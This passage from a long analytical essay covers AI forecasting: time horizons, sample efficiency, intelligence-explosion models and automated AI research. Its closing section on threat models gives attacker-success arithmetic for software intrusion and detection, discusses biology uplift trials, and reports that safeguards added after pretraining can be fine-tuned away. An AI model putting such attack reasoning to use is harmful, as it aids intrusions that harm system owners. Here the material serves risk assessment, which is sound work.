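The formula also counts the full wait for every sample. Developers have largely avoided that wait by training first on trillions of tokens, each of which gives an immediate result, and only then on longer attempts. DeepSeek-AI's run needed just 5.3 million of these longer attempts. According to the review, the choice of wait hardly affected Cotra's date anyway, because her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled each other out.

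Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for using single values where it needed ranges. This made it overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that many forecasters now consider most likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expected an early date for a different reason. He argued that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a new method first. No such method has appeared, but his argument still applies to anyone who thinks today's methods will stall.

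### One example worked both ways

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts in November 2026 and compares a forecaster who tracks time horizons with one who tracks sample efficiency. If the horizon is $h$ now and doubles every $T$ months, it reaches a target $h^*$ after

$$t = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{h^*}{h}\right)$$

months. A data gap of size $G$ that shrinks by a factor of $g$ each year closes after $\ln G / \ln g$ years.

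| What the forecaster tracks | Assumed trend | Time until it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon grows from 27 hours to a work month (167 hours) | Doubles every 3.6 months | 9 months |
| 50% horizon grows from 27 hours to a work year (2,000 hours) | Doubles every 3.6 months | 22 months |
| Work month, with real-work horizons 33 times shorter | Doubles every 3.6 months | 28 months |
| Work year, with real-work horizons 33 times shorter | Doubles every 3.6 months | 41 months |
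| A 10,000-fold data gap closes | Shrinks 10-fold a year | 4 years |
| A 10,000-fold data gap closes | Shrinks 3-fold a year | 8 years |
| A 10,000-fold data gap closes | Shrinks 13-fold at once, then 10% a year | 70 years |
| Models need as few moves as people in unfamiliar games | None needed | Already happened on ARC-AGI-3 |

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work delays the dates surprisingly little. Dividing every horizon by 33 adds about 18 months, whatever the target. That is probably an overestimate here, because Naam measured the 33-fold gap at 80% success, and the gap at 50% seems far smaller. Slower growth in real-work horizons would matter more. If they started 33 times shorter and doubled every seven months, they would reach a work month in four and a half years and a work year in six and a half.

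The sample-efficiency rows rest on weaker evidence. The threefold rate comes from compute efficiency, and the tenfold rate is Ho's best guess for compute efficiency when better data and later training are included. Neither measures how fast learning from data is improving. The 70-year figure comes from small experiments on pretraining recipes, and a single new method could invalidate it.

The gap also may not have to close, since pooling the experience of 10,000 copies would make up for a 10,000-fold gap wherever the work can run in parallel. A forecaster who tracks sample efficiency therefore has to say which kind of learning counts and which harm or job depends on it, because otherwise the same evidence supports any date from this year to the end of the century.

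### When wasteful training pays

As Dwarkesh argues, wasteful training can pay when a developer spreads its cost over enough uses. A simple formula shows where this stops working. Suppose teaching a model a job costs $C$ dollars, the model then saves $s$ dollars a year for each worker it replaces, $n$ people do the job, and after $\tau$ years the job has changed so much that the model has to learn it again. The training pays if

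$$n\,s\,\tau > C$$

With an illustrative training cost of $50 million and a saving of $80,000 per worker per year, $n\tau$ has to exceed 625 for automation to pay. A job that stays the same for five years is then worth automating if more than 125 people do it, while a job that changes every month needs more than 7,500. A model that learned from a hundredth of the data, at a hundredth of the cost, would lower the threshold for the monthly job to 75.

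Dwarkesh makes the same distinction using real jobs. Bank tellers and travel agents did work so predictable that much older technology could replace them. Software engineers often face problems far from anything in the training data, and in June 2026 he was willing to bet that demand for them would be higher in 2028. On this view, sample efficiency determines which jobs AI takes over first, and a forecaster who extrapolates from common tasks will predict the automation of unusual ones too early.

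By November, Patel had moved his dates earlier. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said at least "the better part of a decade". He now thinks AI systems may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and greatly speed up progress after that. In June he had described the labs' plan as automating AI research first, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

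In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities. Poor sample efficiency can explain why today's models haven't replaced most office workers. But if inefficient learners can do the research that makes learning more efficient, we can't infer much about 2030 from today's inefficiency.

### If something fundamental is missing

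The writer Yarrow Bouchard and Steven Byrnes agree that today's AI lacks something basic to human learning, but disagree about almost all of the implications.

In October 2025, Bouchard put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within seven years well below 0.1%. Bouchard's definition of AGI requires a system to learn from as few examples as a person does, because new situations come up constantly in work such as science or journalism. Even driving, which is more routine, had not been fully automated despite years of effort. Nobody knows how to give AI this ability, and Bouchard thinks even a new approach discovered tomorrow would be very unlikely to lead to a working AGI within seven years.

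Some critics say the bar is too high, since a system that learns less efficiently than a person could still automate the work by searching through possibilities, if it is much faster and cheaper. The formula above supports them for any job that many people do in much the same way. Byrnes objects to the seven years instead. He points out that in 2018 language models were the subject of a few obscure papers, and almost nobody would have believed a description of what they could do by 2025. Bouchard replies that seven years of enormous investment still hadn't turned them into AGI. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims AGI must arrive quickly, but it doesn't support odds of less than one in a thousand, because one recent case of very fast progress is enough to make another plausible.

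Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become AGI either. He thinks the brain uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has worked out yet, and that a system built on it might need only one consumer graphics card, even for training. His main evidence is his estimate of how much computing the brain does, with sample efficiency secondary. In late 2025 his median date was somewhat after 2032. But he expects little warning, because the decisive method could remain of only academic interest until shortly before it produces superintelligence.

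On that view, neither variable predicts the date well, because time horizons measure the wrong kind of system and the sample efficiency of today's models improves slowly until someone invents a better learner. A forecaster could only estimate the chance of that discovery each year. At a constant 7% a year, for example, the median date would be about ten years away, but the chance of a discovery within three years would be 19%. The sample-efficiency gap is therefore compatible with both a distant median date and serious near-term risk.

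Those who think known methods can close most of the gap by using more computation expect more gradual progress. One of them gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. They estimate that training an AGI would take at least a thousand times the computing power of the best consumer graphics card, so growth in data centres should help indicate when this will become possible. They also think the gap could stay at a factor of 100 forever without preventing rapid automation. People would keep an advantage only in work that changes faster than developers can retrain a model and that costs more to automate than it pays in wages.

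Whether this camp or Byrnes is right about computation is an empirical question, but it is hard to test in advance. The gains in sample efficiency from ensembles and synthetic text did require extra computation, as the camp predicts. But those methods modify current training, so the computation they need is weak evidence about what an undiscovered method would need.

### A model without a term for sample efficiency

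The AI Futures Project, the small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains the most detailed public model of these dates. The model converts all progress into effective compute and estimates how much certain milestones require. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

AI Futures Project at first used METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. But nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and forecasters disagree about whether the trend will steepen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times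 faster engineers work with AI than without it.

They prefer uplift. In its simplest version, the excess over 1 grows exponentially, so an uplift of $u$ reaches a target $u^*$ after

$$t = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{u^*-1}{u-1}\right)$$

months, where $T$ is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. Raising the target to 32 adds less than four months. The starting value matters more. A METR study found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 adds almost a year.

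The model has no separate term for sample efficiency. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the model implicitly assumes progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland guesses that modelling data explicitly would make the dates a bit later, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. The inputs already reflect some of the effects of poor learning, since an assistant that has to be told everything again each morning gives its users less uplift. But the model assumes that whatever held AI back last year will keep weakening at the same rate.

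Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three reflect what current models do in work their developers have trained them for, and could miss the same obstacle in work that is hard to train for.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) changed the dates again on 10 November. The group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would rather use such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The group members' estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of the group's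 model had implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The model, keeping only runs that match the estimated acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
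| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

These extrapolations have a good recent record compared with more cautious ones. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), from the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that a mid-January forecast of the year's software time horizon already looked clearly too low by early March. But the evidence is strongest for AI research itself. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that faster AI research doesn't show that the resulting systems will match experts in other fields. Tadepalli finds it plausible, but isn't sure, that the need to collect data from those fields would be a bottleneck, and METR's report contains no evidence about this. Sample efficiency would matter most here, because a very efficient learner would need little of that data.

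Other forecasters have moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both told Patel that this difference is not huge. They disagree much more about the 2030s, because Erdil's median of 2040 leaves many years in which expert work still needs people.

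### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how often important work presents a problem that training could not have covered. Bouchard thinks this happens constantly, and Patel thinks it depends on the job. The AI Futures Project relies on trends, which in effect means assuming that such problems are rare enough, or that models handle them well enough, for progress to continue. Researchers could measure this by following a few hundred real projects and recording each time an agent got stuck, whether the problem resembled anything in its training, and how many further examples it needed. OpenAI's internal records are the closest data so far, but they don't separate unfamiliar requests from impossible ones.

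ARC-AGI-3 is the best public evidence on the narrower question of whether current models can learn an unfamiliar system quickly. It should have changed some people's views more than others'.

In 2025, Bouchard listed playing a video game the model had never seen among the tasks on which language models were sure to fail. A year later, frontier models with frozen weights were finishing such games in fewer moves than most people. That result should have changed Bouchard's view the most. A reader might have thought Bouchard's view ten times as likely as the alternative, and given the result a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2026 if Bouchard was right and a 50% chance otherwise. That reader should now consider the two views equally likely. Bouchard could still argue that the games are small and predictable, and that developers may have trained models on similar ones. But that claim is weaker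 than the original, because it concedes that models can learn quickly under some conditions.

Byrnes has less to revise, because he had already granted that language models do remarkable things and his forecast concerns a different kind of system. The result does weaken one reason to think that system is necessary. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that predicted what would happen in a game and checked them against the outcome, which is a crude form of the learned simulation he thinks current AI lacks. The result is no evidence either way on whether the brain's method would run on a single graphics card.

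People who expect known methods to close the gap can count the games as a success. They had argued that a model with rich enough knowledge can learn new patterns from few examples, and that this takes computation. The model did this in the games, at about $340 per game. Their prediction about driving remains untested, and it is harder to meet because a car has to learn from mistakes that are too dangerous to make.

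Patel's June argument was about training, and a model's skill at games doesn't make its pretraining less wasteful. But that skill does reduce the number of situations for which developers must buy training in advance, so he should expect AI to take over somewhat more unusual jobs. The result wouldn't change any input in the AI Futures Project's model. It could lower the group's estimate of how long a Superhuman AI Researcher would need to master other fields, but only fields where experiments are as quick as a move in a game.

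Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is still 13 years later. If he is right about both, the ability to learn a new game quickly was never the main obstacle to automation.

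## Can AI automate AI research before it learns efficiently?

All of these dates depend on whether people or AI systems do the research. A system that needs enormous amounts of data to learn each skill could still become very good at AI research, because the field has produced so much code and so many papers and experimental results to learn from. It might then find a learning method that needs far less data. If it did, how quickly AI improves at AI research would determine when the sample-efficiency gap closes, and a forecaster who tracked only the gap would see little change until shortly before it closed.

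Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, discuss how automating AI research could lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating while the amount of hardware stays roughly fixed. AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them smarter or lets more copies run on the same chips, and the next improvement takes less time.

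### When the loop speeds up

In the usual model, the outcome depends on one number, the returns to software research, $r$. Each time the total research done so far doubles, software efficiency rises by a factor of $2^r$. If $R$ is the total research so far and $S$ is software efficiency, then

$$S = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = kS$$

The second equation assumes that software twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much AI research, and $k$ measures how much research that labour produces. The equations imply that each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{(1-r)/r}$ times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If $r$ is 0.6, each takes 59% more time, so progress keeps slowing.

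That ratio doesn't depend on $k$. An obstacle that only lowers $k$ makes every doubling take longer, but each doubling is still shorter than the last if it would have been without the obstacle. An obstacle that lowers $r$ below 1 stops the acceleration.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, reports that published estimates of $r$ are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Some assume slower software progress than Ho now thinks likely, and correcting this would raise those estimates several-fold. But they also attribute gains from larger training runs to researchers, and those runs can't keep growing on fixed hardware. Ho considers an explosion less likely than before, but still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%.

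### Forethought's argument

In the Forethought essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), research fellow Tom Davidson asks whether a shortage of data could stop the loop. In terms of the model above, he argues that a shortage would lower $k$ without changing $r$.

Davidson places the start of the explosion at parity, when an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The AI systems and humans together might then supply ten times as much thinking as the humans alone. If thinking and computing power matter equally to research, software progress would be about three times as fast ($\sqrt{10}$), and AI progress overall about twice as fast.

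At that point, he expects AI to be much better than people in some ways and much worse in others. It will have read more, and it will think faster and run in many copies, which can make up for learning poorly from little data. Its skill will depend on millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs about today's methods.

That support weakens when AI invents new methods. A model understands the Transformer because its training data includes many explanations and uses of it, and no such writing will exist for whatever replaces it. Adding the AI's own paper to the next training set won't help much, because a model that learns slowly can't learn an idea well from a few documents. Developers would have to generate many varied examples, improve the learning method, or avoid some promising ideas. Davidson calls this burden the "paradigm tax".

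Better training data will also become harder to make. Developers now get it largely from people. OpenAI's Project Mercury, for example, reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to make better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for much longer about each one. Davidson doesn't expect this to be impossible, because people already set and check problems they couldn't solve.

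Davidson argues that both obstacles slow every step by about the same factor. Suppose AI would otherwise take 4 months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, the times become 6 months and 1.5 months, for a total of 7.5 months instead of 5. The second step is still four times as fast as the first. He would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

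Davidson is less worried about the amount of data. Researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, and he says that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less computation and less data. The claim about data is too strong. Shrinking an oversized model saves computation but requires more text, so the trends that forecasters extrapolate could continue without any improvement in sample efficiency. Davidson also says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. The explosion could still begin, but researchers would have to work on sample efficiency specifically, rather than expect it to improve whenever training uses less computation.

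### Would the slowdown stay the same?

Davidson's example leaves a lot of room for error, because progress is already four times as fast in the second step. The table adds a case in which acceleration is weaker and the slowdown grows from 1.5-fold in the first step to 3-fold in the second.

| Slowdown | Strong acceleration | Weak acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months, then 1 | 4 months, then 3 |
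| 1.5-fold in both steps | 6 months, then 1.5 | 6 months, then 4.5 |
| 1.5-fold, then 3-fold | 6 months, then 3 | 6 months, then 9 |

When acceleration is weak, the growing slowdown makes the second step longer than the first. If $r$ is 1.2, a slowdown that grows by just 12% with each doubling of efficiency is enough to end the acceleration. Estimates of $r$ are scattered around 1, so the assumption of a constant slowdown matters much more than the 4-and-1 example suggests.

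The slowdown could grow if each new method were less like the last one people wrote about. AI's first invention might be a variant of the Transformer, which the old tutorials still help to explain, but by its fifth they might be useless. The slowdown could also shrink. Forethought's essay says that the paradigm tax no longer applies once AI has learning methods that can master unfamiliar ideas, which would turn 4 months and 1 month into 6 and 1. Davidson adds that people have to learn new methods too, and nobody has long experience with a technique that was only just invented. Thousands of copies of an AI could practise it at once.

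Davidson's case is stronger for data quality. Above the level of human experts, neither step can draw on human examples, so there is no obvious reason for the second to be affected more. He also considers that improvement may have been getting gradually harder as data approaches that level. Past trends would then already include some of the slowdown, and progress could speed up once AI passes expert level. He thinks this is less likely, because getting examples from people and inventing better ones are different kinds of work.

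He takes another obstacle, which he calls a compute bottleneck, more seriously. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, help more as training runs get larger, so software progress may depend on growth in computing power. If progress would be half as fast without that growth, he says, the estimate of $r$ would also halve. An $r$ of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and the loop would fizzle out. This bottleneck could plausibly prevent an explosion even if AI never ran short of data. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also discusses how it would affect automated researchers with small budgets for experiments, who might never see the benefit of an idea that helps only at large scale.

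### From the data centre to the physical world

If the explosion happens, Davidson expects AI to learn from real work at least about as efficiently as people do, even though it would have developed its learning methods mostly on digital tasks. He accepts that a network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn both. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. People also do string theory with brains that evolved for hunting on the savanna.

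The brain is a weaker example of transfer than it seems, because it went from physical problems to abstract ones rather than the reverse. It evolved in a world with noise, delays and fatal mistakes, and abstract thought came later. AlphaZero learned several board games, but they all had exact rules, and it needed a vast amount of practice at each. The Transformer was first used for text and later worked for robots too, but that doesn't show that it needs little data there.

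Some gains in sample efficiency come from assumptions about a particular field. Test-time training on the ARC puzzles got much of its advantage from rotated and recoloured copies of the puzzles, a method that wasn't available for other reasoning tasks. An automated researcher that tested its ideas only on software could easily find similar shortcuts and mistake them for better learning.

Davidson answers that companies could test for this by developing a method on coding and maths, then checking whether it learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or an old government computer system. Unlike evolution, they could measure transfer directly and drop methods that failed. These tests should expose the narrowest shortcuts, but passing all of them would still be little evidence that a method works on tasks where each attempt takes a week or breaks something.

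Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes sceptics' view that models can't generate realistic data about messy environments until they understand them, and can't understand them without real data. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because safety limited how fast developers could experiment. Both sides mostly agree that some experiments will be slow however good the learner is, such as finding out which drugs slow ageing, which might take 60 years.

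Davidson thinks collecting data on ordinary jobs would be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have over 300 years of experience in each job within four months. He is less certain that companies would share their data, since they might be helping to train a competitor. Developers could offer each company a private copy that learns only from that company's staff, but those copies would learn more slowly than one trained on everyone's data. He guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

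That estimate assumes the efficient learner already exists. If AI still needed a million examples of a task that people perform once a day, 1,000 people would take almost three years to supply them.

### Does good research need a fast learner?

Davidson's argument assumes that AI can reach parity while it still learns slowly. A commenter on the Forethought essay doubts this, because good researchers keep updating their taste in experiments as the field changes. If AI needs thousands of examples to update its taste, its judgement will always lag behind the field. The commenter thinks there is a good chance that a real explosion can't happen before AI learns about as efficiently as people.

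The essay partly answers this in a footnote. At parity, people would in practice still do the parts of research where data is scarce, and AI would do the rest. AI working alone would have to compensate for the lack of data with constant checking, testing and long reasoning. This would slow it down a lot, but its advantages elsewhere could make up for that. An AI company can also watch its systems do research all day, see where they fail and train them on those weaknesses.

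This helps with familiar kinds of judgement, but it partly assumes what the commenter disputes. If taste goes out of date quickly, training on last month's mistakes may not fix next month's. Davidson concedes that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, but he is confident about what happens once it is automated.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, told Transformer that shortages of data will slow research itself. Running an AI laboratory takes many skills that people learn by experience and seldom write down. Reed gives the example of every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their job. Developers would need months of this data to begin, and their first attempt would probably fail. Delays like this could add several years. Reed also expects automated researchers to be worst at inventing new paradigms.

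His chipmaking example matters less here, because a software explosion doesn't need new chips. His last point is more damaging to Davidson's argument, which requires AI to find a new and much more efficient way to learn.

Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds training environments, gives a smaller example. Teaching models to resist hidden malicious instructions takes people who are very good at writing such instructions, and there are few of them to hire. McIntyre says that trying to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

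### What AI researchers can already do

AI is already speeding up some research. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated rate of improvement ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other labs. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

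In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the current speedup already meets Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. It also matches the overall speed that Davidson expects at parity, though AI is probably still well short of parity by his definition. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate.

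If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Much of the speed-up therefore probably comes from AI helping with work that people still lead. AI can speed up research before it can replace researchers, and so before anyone has solved sample efficiency, but this speed-up doesn't show that AI could continue the research without them.

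Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. On such tasks, an agent with a reliable way to score its attempts can try many ideas and keep only the good ones, if each attempt uses few resources.

An agent choosing between ideas it hasn't tried has no such score to go by. gentic.news, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that in research sessions the best model picked a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. It also reports that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and seeing when an approach is a dead end. Picking the next step is probably easier than either, because the model can see what has just happened and the consequences usually follow soon. Choosing a whole project means predicting the result of months of work.

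Poor judgement about which ideas to test might force a lab to run several times as many full-scale tests, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas, of which 10 would work in a frontier model, and can test only 10 at full scale. Picking at random would find 0.1 good ideas on average. Now suppose a judge scores each idea, and the scores of good and bad ideas follow bell curves of equal width. A judge who ranks a good idea above a bad one 75% of the time would find 0.8 good ideas on average in the top 10, while one who does so 60% of the time would find about 0.25. The weaker judge would have to test about 40 ideas, four times as many, to find as many good ones as the better judge. The extra tests would be a serious problem if each were a large training run rather than an experiment costing a few dollars.

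### Researchers who expect a slower course

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Patel in September that research still gets stuck where models have worse judgement or can't check themselves well enough. A model can write far more code than a person, but that doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive. Schulman expects each new model to remove some weaknesses and reveal others, and can't say how many times this will repeat.

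Patel had asked what could prevent superintelligence by 2036. Millidge named the failure to generalise, which he considers unlikely. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, said the answer depends on how far today's combination of Transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Even a million AI researchers slightly better than any human, he said, might only refine a poor design if they searched too close to it.

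Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, expects AI development to speed up greatly but not explosively. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that agents can already improve a single number, such as a model's loss, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He also argues that each added agent brings more repetition and waste, so progress would be closer to linear than exponential. In the model above, this argument concerns both $r$ and $k$.

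By October, Lambert (2026) thought it reasonable to predict that AI would automate research on the architecture and data of current models within two to three years (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*). That would make AI much cheaper, but Lambert doesn't expect it to make models "dramatically different in nature". On this view, automated research would quickly improve compute efficiency but might leave sample efficiency almost unchanged.

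Patel replies that AI research rewards the kind of work models are good at. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method makes training cheaper or the model smarter. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be enough. The Transformer might be an example. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

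Sample efficiency suits this approach better than Lambert's distinction suggests, because it is easy to score. Q Labs' contest already scores it, and people improved it tenfold within weeks. An automated researcher with mediocre judgement could try thousands of approaches to that problem. But the best-scoring method might learn well only from English web pages, or lose its advantage in a larger model. Finding that out would take expensive tests, and their expense is why good judgement is valuable.

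An efficient learner might also arise without self-improvement. Genewein's *What comes after AGI?* (2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, lists four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement. Davidson's argument combines the second and fourth routes, because it requires self-improvement to produce the new way of learning. Better coordination could get more research out of agents that each still learn slowly, so a failure to find an efficient learner wouldn't rule out rapid progress.

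Researchers could test the disputed step before any intelligence explosion by giving AI agents a fixed computing budget and asking them to reduce the number of examples a model needs in a few digital fields. They could then measure the saving at ten and a hundred times the scale, in digital fields the agents had never seen, and on a physical task such as controlling a robot arm. Davidson should expect most of the saving to persist. If it disappeared outside the original fields, that would show that the agents can raise a sample efficiency score without building a model that can handle unfamiliar tasks.

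## How the choice changes the threats to prepare for

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, the steps they take, and what they need to take them. Those steps require skills, and some skills can be practiced far more often than others. Even a slow learner will have had enough practice at the common ones by the end of training, so a test of present capability should reveal the danger. But if a threat depends on a skill that can rarely be practiced, a system can appear safe on that test and become dangerous later by learning quickly from the few attempts it gets.

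### Software attacks

Someone who wants to break into a program can usually install a copy of it, try thousands of approaches and find out within seconds whether each one worked. Reinforcement learning does best under these conditions, so developers can train a model to do this without any improvement in sample efficiency. For this threat, forecasters should track what models can already do.

OpenAI got its first warning about GPT-6 Astra from tests of this kind. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal testing, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in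 many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Less than four weeks passed between the first suspicion and the conclusion. Testing can't begin until a model exists, so a forecaster who wants more notice has to extrapolate from the scores of earlier models.

Evaluators who allow one attempt per task will also underestimate what an attacker can do. If a model finds a usable flaw in only 2% of its attempts and failed attempts do the attacker no harm, 100 independent attempts give an 87% chance of finding at least one.

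An attacker inside a live network can't copy it to practise on, and a clumsy move may alert the defenders. If each attempt has the same 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of being detected, the attacker has only a 17% chance of succeeding before detection. The attacker therefore has to learn from each failure, so sample efficiency matters more for moving around an unfamiliar network than for finding flaws in a program. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that frontier models already learn quickly when every move gets an immediate response, although a network defended by people is less predictable than those games.

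### Laboratory work

Practice is much scarcer in parts of biology. An experiment can take days or weeks, and people learn much of the skill by doing and seldom write it down. A language model also depends on its user to carry out the physical work and describe what happened.

Two studies from this period had contrasting results. Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote difficult questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with help from language models or with only the internet. About 5% of the language-model group (roughly four people) finished the whole sequence, compared with 7% of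 the internet-only group (roughly five).

The trial doesn't rule out that models help substantially. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and the pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models have also improved a lot since the trial. But a forecaster who looked only at the written test would have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory.

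A novice's poor reports may explain part of the difference. Suppose an experiment fails for one of 16 equally likely reasons, and each new attempt answers one yes-or-no question about the cause. Finding the cause takes 4 bits of information. If the user reports each result correctly with probability $q$, a report carries at most $1 - H(q)$ bits, where $H$ is the formula used earlier for pass-or-fail rewards.

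| Share of reports that are correct | Most information per report | Attempts needed, at least about | Time at one attempt a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 4 | 1 month |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 8 | 2 months |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 34 | 8 months |

Even a perfectly efficient learner can't beat these limits with the same starting knowledge and the same kind of report. A model that already knew enough to narrow the causes to four would need half as many attempts. One that could interpret photographs might get several bits from each. Tests of what a model knows are therefore still useful, but they don't measure how well it learns from a user's reports. Researchers running trials with novices could measure this by recording how many failed attempts the model needs to identify the problem, and whether that number falls from one model to the next. A steep fall would give earlier warning than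 the share of novices who finish, because it could show up while nearly all of them still fail.

Learning from few examples matters most for threats nobody has produced before, because there are few records to train on. The threshold for novel weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns a model that can replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists for a well-funded team. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a model that could complete the work without people if connected to laboratory equipment. Automated laboratories would make this kind of learning less necessary, since a system that can run thousands of experiments needs to learn only a little from each. Biological threats would then become more like software attacks, and present capability would be a better guide to them.

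### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can try to keep a model ignorant by removing dangerous material from its pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing two or more terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

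The researchers measured the effect of filtering with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Many of these were easy to guess, and choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. After the researchers removed questions that models could guess without reading them, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. In other subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

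The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. This took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models resisted retraining for 10,000. This experiment comes close to measuring sample efficiency, because it tracks a model's score as the model is trained on more text about the subject.

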